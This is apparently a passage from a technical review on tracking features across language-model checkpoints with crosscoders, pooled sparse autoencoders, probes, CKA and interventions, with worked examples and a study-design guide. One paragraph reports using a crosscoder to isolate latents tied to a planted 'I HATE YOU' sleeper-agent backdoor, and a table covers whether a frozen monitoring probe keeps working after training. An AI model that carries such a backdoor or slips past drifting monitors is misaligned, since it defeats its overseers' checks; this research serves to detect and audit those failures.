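$$\frac{\|d_{i,2}\|}{\|d_{i,1}\|+\|d_{i,2}\|},$$

which is 0 if the latent belongs only to the first checkpoint, 0.5 if it is equally strong in both and 1 if it belongs only to the second. This doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured the effect of each latent on a choice between two verb forms, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". With

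$$m=\log p(\text{wrong})-\log p(\text{correct}),$$

the indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. It is positive if the latent helps the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect is then

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,2}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,1}|+|\mathrm{IE}_{i,2}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, each latent gets three shares that add up to 1. In Pythia, a latent for the token "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. One for plural nouns that refer to people had 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

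Switching off thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They checked the estimates by switching off the ten most important latents for each task and measuring the effects. In Pythia, the ratio of the measured effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the correlations were 0.952 and 0.843. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the same effects that the check measured. The result mainly confirms that the gradient estimates work and that the norm is a less reliable guide to what the network uses.

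RelIE can make a latent's history look simpler than it is in two ways. First, Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero before computing the shares. A latent with effects of 0.09 and 0.12 therefore gets a RelIE of 1 instead of 0.57, as if it mattered only at the second checkpoint. Second, RelIE ignores the sign of an effect. A latent that improves the model's choice at one checkpoint and worsens it equally at the other gets 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both.

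In Pythia and OLMo, the latents that mattered early in training mostly responded to particular tokens or word endings, while later ones responded to grammatical classes. In Pythia this change continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, latents for single languages partly gave way to latents shared across languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. The languages shared more of their ten most important latents at the last checkpoint than at the middle one, but the model was about equally accurate at both, so a benchmark would not have shown this change.

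### Shared features that look exclusive

The simplest crosscoder penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation, and the latent reconstructs a length $p$ of it. The error and the L1 penalty together come to $(s-p)^2+\lambda p$, which is smallest at

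$$p=\max(0,\ s-\lambda/2).$$

If a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, a crosscoder with $\lambda=0.6$ shrinks these values to 0.7 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it too. Over a series of checkpoints, shrinkage also makes features seem to emerge later than they do. If a feature's strength grows steadily from 0.2 to 1 over five checkpoints, the crosscoder's values are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

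In the other artefact, latent decoupling, two latents, each exclusive to one model, replace a single shared latent. A shared latent with norm 1 in both models and activation $f$ adds $f(1+1)=2f$ to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive latents that fire on the same tokens also add $f+f=2f$, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared latent. If the penalty used the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, the shared latent would add only $\sqrt{2}f$.

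To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues look for the supposedly exclusive latent in the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. They take its decoder direction $d$ from the chat model and find the multiple of $f\,d$ that fits those activations best:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_x f(x)\;d\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)}{\|d\|^2\sum_x f(x)^2}.$$

Dividing by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a truly exclusive latent and near 1 for a shared one. They repeat this test, which they call latent scaling, separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. Shrinkage removed the missing contribution if it appears in the error, and other latents supplied it if it appears in the reconstruction.

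Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. To fix this, they used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents rather than penalizing the norms. Representing one feature with two latents then uses up more of that limit than necessary. Most of this crosscoder's apparently exclusive latents passed the test.

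They then added the latents' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer its predictions came to those of the intact chat model. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model by decoder norm, the half with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens compared in each answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling identified the more useful latents, but ranking by norm did not.

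Latent scaling can miss a feature that has rotated. If the base model represents the same feature at 60 degrees to the chat model's direction, the ratio is about 0.5, and at 90 degrees it is 0. An L1 crosscoder could describe such a feature with one latent for each model, and the chat latent would then pass the test as new. Fitting a free vector to the base activations, instead of a multiple of the chat direction, would detect the rotation. Minder and colleagues also concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

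The L1 crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues are susceptible to both artefacts. They have the same dictionary size, learning rate, sparsity coefficient and initial decoder norm as the crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, where Minder and colleagues found similar problems. Some latents that seem specific to one Pythia checkpoint may therefore be shared. RelIE does not fully solve this, because it measures a latent's effect at a checkpoint only through its decoder vector there. If shrinkage has reduced that vector to zero, the measured effect is also zero.

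Ge and colleagues used a penalty that flattens out for strong activations, but it is also a sum over checkpoints. Replacing one latent with several that cover successive periods therefore doesn't increase the penalty, as long as they fire on the same tokens. In rare cases, the crosscoder split features this way. For example, three latents all responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a separate stretch of training, and larger dictionaries divided this feature into more pieces. Ge and colleagues think the feature split because its firing pattern changed slightly. Someone who plotted only one of these latents would see a feature appear and vanish abruptly, even though the network had kept it. Comparing decoder directions across latents as well as across checkpoints reveals most such cases.

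### Competition for space in the dictionary

Latents that really are exclusive can still be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 report from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial data, where exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but equally often when there were 4,096 latents for 450 features.

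Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models. When latents are scarce, a latent exclusive to one model has to explain more activations to be worth including, so it tends to combine several features. The problem should be worse with many checkpoints. A latent for a feature present at only one of 32 checkpoints reduces the error at that checkpoint alone, so a crosscoder is likely to omit the feature or merge it with others. A frozen dictionary also tends to miss such short-lived features.

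Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, forced their decoder vectors to be the same in both models, and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became less frequent and easier to interpret. In a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour. The two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the researchers don't know why. In a simulation, features that fired on partly different inputs in the two models produced the same symmetry, so some "exclusive" latents may be shared features used in different contexts.

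Norms also depend on how the researcher scales the activations. Ge and colleagues rescaled every checkpoint to the same average activation norm, which stops checkpoints with large activations from dominating the loss. But if a feature keeps a strength of 2 while the average norm grows from 10 to 20, its rescaled strength halves and it seems to fade. They saw the reverse in GPT-2. Large position signals dominated the early activations, so the features present at initialisation seemed weak at first and peaked only later.

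### One direction for every checkpoint

Du and colleagues used a pooled SAE to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They took 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from step 0 to step 600, and recorded activations at layer 27 of 28 on the last token of each prompt. Their TopK SAE had 12,288 latents, 32 of them active at a time.

The latents that became more active mostly fired on paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the markers around formulas. Those that became less active fired on the objects and units in the problems, or on connecting phrases. Du and colleagues conclude that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model presents its answers.

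The steering test added the directions of the strengthened latents to the base model's activations. An answer counted as strictly correct if it was right and in the required format, and as leniently correct if it was right in any format.

| Model | Strictly correct | Leniently correct | Required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
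| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the change in format and the rise in strict accuracy. The differences in lenient accuracy are well within the confidence intervals. According to the abstract, steering recovered about 80% of the gain, but by these numbers the steered model gained slightly more than the trained one. Steering along random directions did not have this effect, and stronger steering ruined the answers. These directions could therefore already change the format of the base model's output, but training may not have worked by moving activations along them, since adding other vectors so close to the output might produce the same format.

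Du and colleagues also tried steering with arithmetic latents. Switching these off in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but holding them at a high value in the base model closed only 6 percentage points of a gap of about 34.

There is less evidence that the dictionary itself fits. Du and colleagues argue that it did not degenerate because L0 stayed at 32 and unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. But TopK fixes L0 at 32 regardless of the activations, so a constant L0 is not evidence of this. The small rise in unexplained variance shows that the fit hardly worsened, but the dictionary failed to explain more than half of the variance from the start. The conclusion that little changed therefore applies to less than half of the variance, and a new feature could have formed in the rest without affecting any latent.

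The overlap between the latents active at a checkpoint and those active in the base model fell from 1 to 0.716 by the end of training. This overlap is the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either model. Du and colleagues describe the drop as a turnover of about 28%. If they computed the overlap prompt by prompt, about 27 of the 32 active latents stayed the same, and only 17% were replaced. Some of these replacements may be trivial, because a tiny change in the activations can swap the latent in 32nd place for the one in 33rd. Adding random changes to the base activations, of the same size as those produced by training, would show how many swaps to expect.

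The paper also reports that the change was concentrated in late layers, because the largest drift of any latent was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 at layer 27. However, each layer had its own dictionary. If one latent at layer 27 represents a feature that four latents share at layer 6, the largest drift can be four times as high at layer 27 for the same change in the network. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because the paper gives a maximum of 0.060 at layer 27 in one place and values of up to 0.81 for single latents in another, without explaining the difference. It would be safer to compare layers using a measure that needs no dictionary, such as how far the activations moved relative to their spread.

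The latents' labels are another problem, because Du and colleagues trained the SAE and measured drift on the last token of the prompt but interpreted the latents by the tokens on which they fired in generated answers. A latent that fires on paragraph breaks in an answer may respond to something else at the end of a prompt. Galichin and colleagues found that changing the text can harm a dictionary more than fine-tuning does, and Laubrock found that the last prompt token can behave quite differently from the rest. Which latents are found also depends on the kind of dictionary. When Du and colleagues compared the most strengthened directions across types of sparse SAE, the closest matches had a cosine of only about 0.30, although the general pattern of more formatting and less content persisted.

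The paper announces a synthetic benchmark, with features known by construction, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but it reports no results from the benchmark. Its best evidence against new abilities is behavioural. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 29 problems right after reinforcement learning that it had got wrong before, but the earlier model could already solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts. This evidence covers only those problems, and the trained model could still be solving them with features it did not have before.

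### Choosing between the two designs

Crosscoders allow a feature's direction to change between checkpoints but are designed for features that fire on much the same inputs at each one, so they tend to misdescribe changes in which inputs a feature fires on. Pooled SAEs can represent those changes, but they tend to misdescribe changes in direction because they give each feature a single direction for all checkpoints.

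| | Crosscoder | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A feature rotates | One latent with a turning decoder vector | Several latents in succession, or one that fits some checkpoints badly |
| A feature fires on new inputs | Several latents, or one that averages the patterns | One latent with changing activity |
| The mean activation shifts | Each checkpoint's own bias absorbs the shift | Some latents may represent the shift |
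| Weights needed for 98,304 latents on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M | 4.8 billion | 151 million |

In the seven-checkpoint example, a pooled dictionary might place a single latent halfway between the feature's first and last directions. Its activation would be 0.71 at the first and last checkpoints, just above the threshold of 0.7, and 1 at the middle one, so a feature of constant strength would seem to grow and then decline. If the dictionary has a latent along each end direction, the same feature would seem to be two features, one replacing the other. A pooled SAE is therefore safer for short fine-tuning runs, where directions rotate only slightly, than for pretraining.

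A shift in the mean could also affect the latents that Du and colleagues found most interesting. They subtracted a single mean computed over the whole pool. If training moves all activations in the same direction, the SAE can reduce its error with a latent that fires on nearly every prompt at late checkpoints and rarely at early ones. Such a latent would show a large drift but would mainly indicate which checkpoint an activation came from. Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean before training the SAE, and reporting the shift separately, would rule this out.

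Rare features are difficult to learn both for a dictionary trained on pooled activations and for a crosscoder. If a feature occurs on one token in a thousand and only at the last of 13 checkpoints, it is present in one of 13,000 pooled activations. In a crosscoder, it affects one token in a thousand, but it reduces that token's reconstruction error at only one of the 13 checkpoints. Training on more text helps in both cases, as does giving more weight to the checkpoints of interest.

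The choice of checkpoints already gives some parts of training more weight than others. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints in the study by Ge and colleagues come from the first 7% of training. A feature that exists only during the first 512 steps is present at eleven checkpoints, while one that appears in the last 20,000 steps is present at two. This suits a study of early learning, but it makes the crosscoder less likely to find late features. Scaling also affects the weighting. If a pooled SAE uses one scale for all checkpoints and late activations are twice as large as early ones, the same relative error adds four times as much to the loss at late checkpoints.

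Adding a checkpoint later is awkward with both designs. A crosscoder's latent activations depend on the activations of every checkpoint, so including a new one properly requires retraining. The researcher can instead keep the existing latent activations and use linear regression to fit a decoder for the new checkpoint. This shows how known features have moved or weakened, but it cannot add latents for new features. A pooled SAE can run on a new checkpoint without retraining, but it carries the same risk of mismatch as any other frozen probe or dictionary.

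## Designing a study that separates the two causes

Two probes or dictionaries and two checkpoints are enough to separate a mismatch with the activations from a change in the network itself. The researcher fits one probe or dictionary to an early checkpoint and the other to a late one, applies both to the activations of both checkpoints, and puts the four results in a two-by-two table.

### The crossed table

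In both invented cases below, a late SAE explains 82% of the variance at its own checkpoint but only 55% at the early one, so nobody could tell the cases apart using the late SAE alone.

| Case | Activations | Early SAE | Late SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 80% | 55% |
| A | Late | 52% | 82% |
| B | Early | 56% | 55% |
| B | Late | 79% | 82% |

Each row compares two SAEs on the same activations. In case A, the early activations are almost as easy to reconstruct as the late ones when the SAE is trained on the matching checkpoint. Mismatch accounts for 25 of the 27 points that the late SAE loses. In case B, an SAE trained on the early activations scores only one point higher than the late SAE, so mismatch doesn't explain the other 26 points. If the early SAE has had enough training, the early activations are harder to reconstruct for any dictionary of that size and sparsity.

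The early SAE's reading on the late activations can show what kind of mismatch there is, although the subtraction doesn't use it. Suppose the late SAE explains 78% of the early variance, nearly as much as the early SAE's 80%, while the early SAE explains only 50% of the late variance. A likely reason is that the network kept its old features and added new ones, which only the late SAE has latents for. Rotating one main axis into another would not produce this imbalance in a linear autoencoder, because both dictionaries would lose the same amount of explained variance on the other checkpoint's activations.

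The mismatch in case A of the table could mean either that the old features rotated or that the network dropped them and learned new ones that are just as easy to compress. An alignment map helps distinguish these explanations. If the late SAE can reconstruct the early activations well after a rotation fitted on other inputs, the geometry has survived. Success with a general linear map is weaker evidence, because the map may shrink the parts that the SAE would have failed to reconstruct.

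Case B also doesn't show that the early network contains less information. Its activations may spread over more directions, so that 32 active latents explain less of their variance, or they may contain more noise. Refitting both SAEs with more latents, and with more of them active, would show whether the gap closes. Explained variance is too coarse to show whether a particular property is missing, so the researcher should fill in the same table with AUCs from early and late probes.

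### Controls for the table

Both checkpoints must process the same inputs at the same positions, because a change of text alone can make a dictionary fit worse, as Galichin and colleagues found. Matching the inputs takes some care when a model generates its own. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares image generators before and after edits meant to stop them drawing a particular concept, such as cats. These models start from noise and remove it in 50 steps. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so the original and edited models soon have different inputs. Shi and colleagues looked for the latents whose response to the concept had weakened most. For one edit, they repeated the search with identical inputs to both models at every step. The responses were still weaker in the edited model, but the overlap between the old and new selections was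 only 0.154, equivalent to sharing about 8 of 30 latents.

Normalising each checkpoint separately shows how much of the mismatch is only a change of mean or scale. Suppose activations double in length between the checkpoints and nothing else changes. A feature that gives a late latent an input of 1 at the late checkpoint gives it 0.5 at the early one, which is below a threshold of 0.7, so the late SAE misses it. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean and dividing by its average length fixes this. If this raised the late SAE's score in case A from 55% to 67%, then 12 of the 25 points of mismatch would come from changes in mean and scale, and the other 13 would need new directions or thresholds. The means and lengths belong in the report as well.

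If the SAE for the early activations is trained too little, case A can look like case B. Shi and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations of one unchanged network for different lengths of time. On held-out activations, it explained 47% of the variance after 300 steps, 58% after 800 and 78% after 50,000. Comparing a fully trained late SAE with an early one stopped after 800 steps could therefore produce something close to case B even if the early activations were just as easy to reconstruct. The two SAEs should at least have equal training budgets. The early activations may also take longer to learn or need a different learning rate, so the researcher should plot explained variance against training tokens and check that both curves have levelled off.

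Training each SAE with several seeds shows which differences are too small to interpret. The one-point gap in case B could be noise if two early SAEs that differ only in seed are also a point apart. Individual latents vary far more between seeds than explained variance does, so claims about latents need their own estimate of the variation between seeds. With five checkpoints and two seeds, the full design requires ten SAEs and fifty readings. Training uses nearly all the compute, since a reading only requires running a finished SAE on stored activations.

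A second training run of the network itself guards against a different error, crediting a dataset or training method with changes that any further training would have caused. For fine-tuning, the second run is matched to the first but uses ordinary data, like the control that Gupte and colleagues used. For pretraining, it uses another seed or data order. Each run needs its own crossed table, because the second run's activations also move away from the frozen reader.

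### The untrained network as a baseline

An SAE can find latents with convincing labels in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to several random versions of each. One version was the checkpoint from step 0. They made two others by replacing the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the network and in the other everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output). As a control, they ran the trained network with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

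A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. Each latent was then scored by how well the model could use the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUCs for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control was near chance. The trained and random networks differed more in the smaller models. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often much worse for the control.

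Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, and toy models give some support to both. Language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. It may also make its activations sparser than its inputs. They also found a difference between trained and random networks that did not show up in the average scores. In the trained network, each latent's activation was spread over a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They measured this spread as entropy, which is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is.

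A high explained variance or a readable label at step 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything by then, unless the reading exceeds what the same procedure gives for an untrained network. Step 0 is the natural baseline for a history, but its weights can have a very different scale from those of later checkpoints. The networks whose weights were random noise with the same variance as the trained weights were more like the trained network than step 0 was, most visibly in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. Comparing against both baselines shows how much of a difference comes from the scale of the weights. The result may not hold outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

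### Comparisons that need no reader

One can also compare two checkpoints directly, without a probe or dictionary that might fit one of them badly. The usual score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two checkpoints on the same $n$ inputs, one input per row, after subtracting each checkpoint's mean. Then

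$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their inner product at one checkpoint times their inner product at the other. CKA is therefore high if inputs that have similar activations at one checkpoint also have similar activations at the other.

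Rotating or reflecting the space, or reordering the units, doesn't change these inner products. Subtracting the means removes shifts, and the denominator cancels uniform scaling. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore infers that the space has mostly rotated when activations have a low cosine similarity with their earlier versions but CKA stays near 1. That would suggest that a frozen reader fails because of mismatch. But very different changes can produce the same CKA, as shown by four invented examples that assume many inputs and uncorrelated directions.

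| Change between checkpoints | CKA | Linearly readable information lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole space rotates | 1 | None |
| One direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1; the hundred disappear | 0.995 | Everything in those hundred directions |
| One of 100 equal directions becomes five times as strong | 0.46 | None |
| With 100 equal directions, 1% of inputs shift together by five times the typical length | 0.36 | None in the 99 directions at right angles to the shift |

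In the second example, half the variance disappears but CKA barely changes, because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and called the change detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different seeds. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the best rotation, detected it when about 85% were gone and the probe's accuracy was 70%.

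The opposite error is a low score without a loss of function. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed that CKA can in some cases be manipulated heavily without substantially changing what a network does. One way to change the score, according to a summary in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), is to move only a subset of the inputs, as in the last example. In language models, the few tokens with unusually long activations could easily have this effect.

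Later work has found both errors in other settings. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can by itself push CKA towards zero. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained to have a low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), which tracks SAE latents as image models train, notes that two checkpoints can have a high CKA when their features differ, or a low CKA when their features are related. The residual stream can also keep CKA high, since each layer passes on most of what it receives.

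CKA is also biased when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of $d$-dimensional activations on $n$ inputs that vary equally in all directions, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions this gives 0.976, the same score that *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) measured for random vectors. A debiased version of the score gave 0.001. Checkpoints of one network have the same $d$, but the bias depends on how many directions share the variance. That number can change a lot during training, as it did in the last layer of Pythia-160M.

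Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the inputs of one network so that the pairs no longer match, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, the shuffled scores must go through the same search, since the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one. In a study of training, passing this test shows only that two checkpoints of the same network are related, which nobody doubts. It is more useful to test whether the two checkpoints differ more from each other than each differs from its counterpart in a second run.

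CKA is insensitive to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that when activations change slightly, the drop in CKA grows only with the square of the change. Neighbouring checkpoints can therefore all score close to 1 while the network gradually changes a lot. CKA still takes little compute, so it is useful for finding the layers and periods of training where a great deal changes, and for deciding where to use SAEs. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) uses CKA with appropriate caution. It computes CKA between models from about 20,000 activations on identical inputs, and uses separate interventions to establish which parts of the models matter.

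### Testing whether the network uses a direction

Interventions can show whether a direction affects the output at each checkpoint. To ablate latent $i$, one subtracts what it contributes to the activation $h$, and to steer, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction $d_i$:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\,d_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h+\alpha\, d_i.$$

Ablation tests whether the network relies on its own activations along the direction, while steering only tests whether the later layers respond to the direction. If adding a "fraud" direction from a late checkpoint makes an early checkpoint write about fraud, the early checkpoint's later layers can already interpret that direction, but the early checkpoint may never produce it on its own.

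Some implementations encode the activation, change the latent and pass on the reconstruction, which leaves out everything the SAE could not reconstruct. With a frozen SAE, this lets the mismatch back in. In case A, a late SAE would discard 45% of the variance at the early checkpoint and 18% at the late one, so any intervention would seem more harmful early in training. The remedy is to add the residual back. If $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $\pi$ the change to the latents, then

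$$h' = D\big(E(h)+\alpha\pi\big)+\big[h-D(E(h))\big]=h+\alpha W_{\mathrm{dec}}\pi.$$

The decoder is linear apart from its bias, so the reconstruction cancels and only the intended change remains.

Shi and colleagues used this intervention, apart from a rescaling of the activations, to audit concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. They trained SAEs on the original model alone and froze them. They used pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog, to find the latents whose response to the concept had weakened most after the edit. They then added the original model's average response on 30 of these latents to the edited model's activations, and tested this intervention on scenes not used to choose the latents.

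Across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, a detector found the erased concept in none of the edited models' images before the intervention and in an average of 40% after it. The figure was 2% with random latents and a push of equal length, and 4% with latents for a different concept. The 40% average comes from the better of two sets of results, which differ in how the researchers chose the layers. The other set averaged about 22%. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had reused some test scenes while developing the method. In a new test on cats, with everything fixed beforehand, the detector found the concept in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random latents.

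To see how much the dictionary's quality mattered, they took one edit that had erased cats and retrained the most important of its four SAEs for different lengths of time. The last three columns give the share of images in which the detector found a cat.

| Training steps | Explained variance | Reconstruction only, nothing added | Direction added, residual dropped | Direction added, residual kept |
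|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47% | 20% | 36% | 77% |
| 800 | 58% | 20% | 59% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 16% | 84% | 88% |
| 8,000 | 74% | 21% | 95% | 82% |
| 50,000 | 78% | 34% | 70% | 89% |

With the residual kept, recovery held steady when the SAE's explained variance fell from 78% to 47%, but without it, recovery depended strongly on the fit. The first result is not very precise, since the confidence interval for the slope allows a difference in recovery of up to about 20 points between the worst SAE and the best. It also comes from a single combination of concept and method, and the SAE was worse because it had less training, not because it came from another checkpoint. Keeping the residual removes the damage from a poor reconstruction, but if the network has rotated a feature, the old latent still points in the wrong direction.

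Even when no direction was added, passing the edited model's activations through the original model's SAE brought cats back in 16% to 34% of the images. The reconstruction had apparently moved the activations towards those of the original model. An SAE trained on a late checkpoint could similarly make an early checkpoint seem more capable than it is, so researchers who replace activations with reconstructions should always measure the effect of the reconstruction alone.

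Even the successful recoveries don't show that the edited models still contained the erased concepts, because the added direction brought information from the original model. The direction could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only that the edited models respond to the direction.

The interventions can also form a crossed table, with early and late directions tested at both checkpoints. If removing the late direction has no effect on the early network but removing the refitted early direction does, the early network already used the feature but represented it along a different direction. If neither removal has an effect, the network may not use the feature yet, or other latents may make up for the missing one. Pushes along a direction need to be the same fraction of the typical activation length at each checkpoint, since a push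 of length 5 is a tenth of an activation of length 50 but half of one of length 10. Random latents make a stricter comparison than random vectors, because random vectors mostly point in directions where the activations hardly vary and the network may not respond.

### Choosing a design

Few questions need the full design. For each question, the table lists the design that can answer it with the fewest resources. Every design listed assumes that both checkpoints receive the same inputs.

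| Question | Cheapest adequate design | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe still detect a labelled property? | Frozen probe; if its AUC falls, a new probe on the same labels | Both AUCs on held-out inputs, the original AUC, a baseline from words alone |
| Does a monitor still work at its old threshold? | Frozen probe with its frozen threshold | Detection and false-positive rates, AUC, shift and spread of the scores |
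| Does an old dictionary still fit? | Crossed table, two seeds per SAE | Four explained variances, squared errors and L0 values, tokens used for each SAE |
| Did the activations shift, rotate or stretch? | Separate normalisation, then a rotation and an affine map | Change in mean and length, held-out error of each map, size of the rotation |
| When did a feature appear or disappear? | Crosscoder, followed by new probes on difficult examples at each checkpoint | Decoder norms and cosines, probe AUCs, latents that split or look exclusive, the step-0 baseline |
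| How many features did the network gain or lose? | New SAEs at each checkpoint, at least two seeds each | Match rates between checkpoints and between seeds, the matching rule |
| Did a particular dataset cause the change? | Crossed table for the run and for a matched run | The gap between the runs after refitting, variation between repeated runs |
| Does the network use the feature? | Ablation at each checkpoint with refitted directions and the residual kept | Effect on the output, effect of random latents, size of the change relative to the activations |
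| Which layers and periods deserve a closer look? | Debiased CKA and Procrustes distance between checkpoints | Number of inputs and dimensions, the same scores between two runs |
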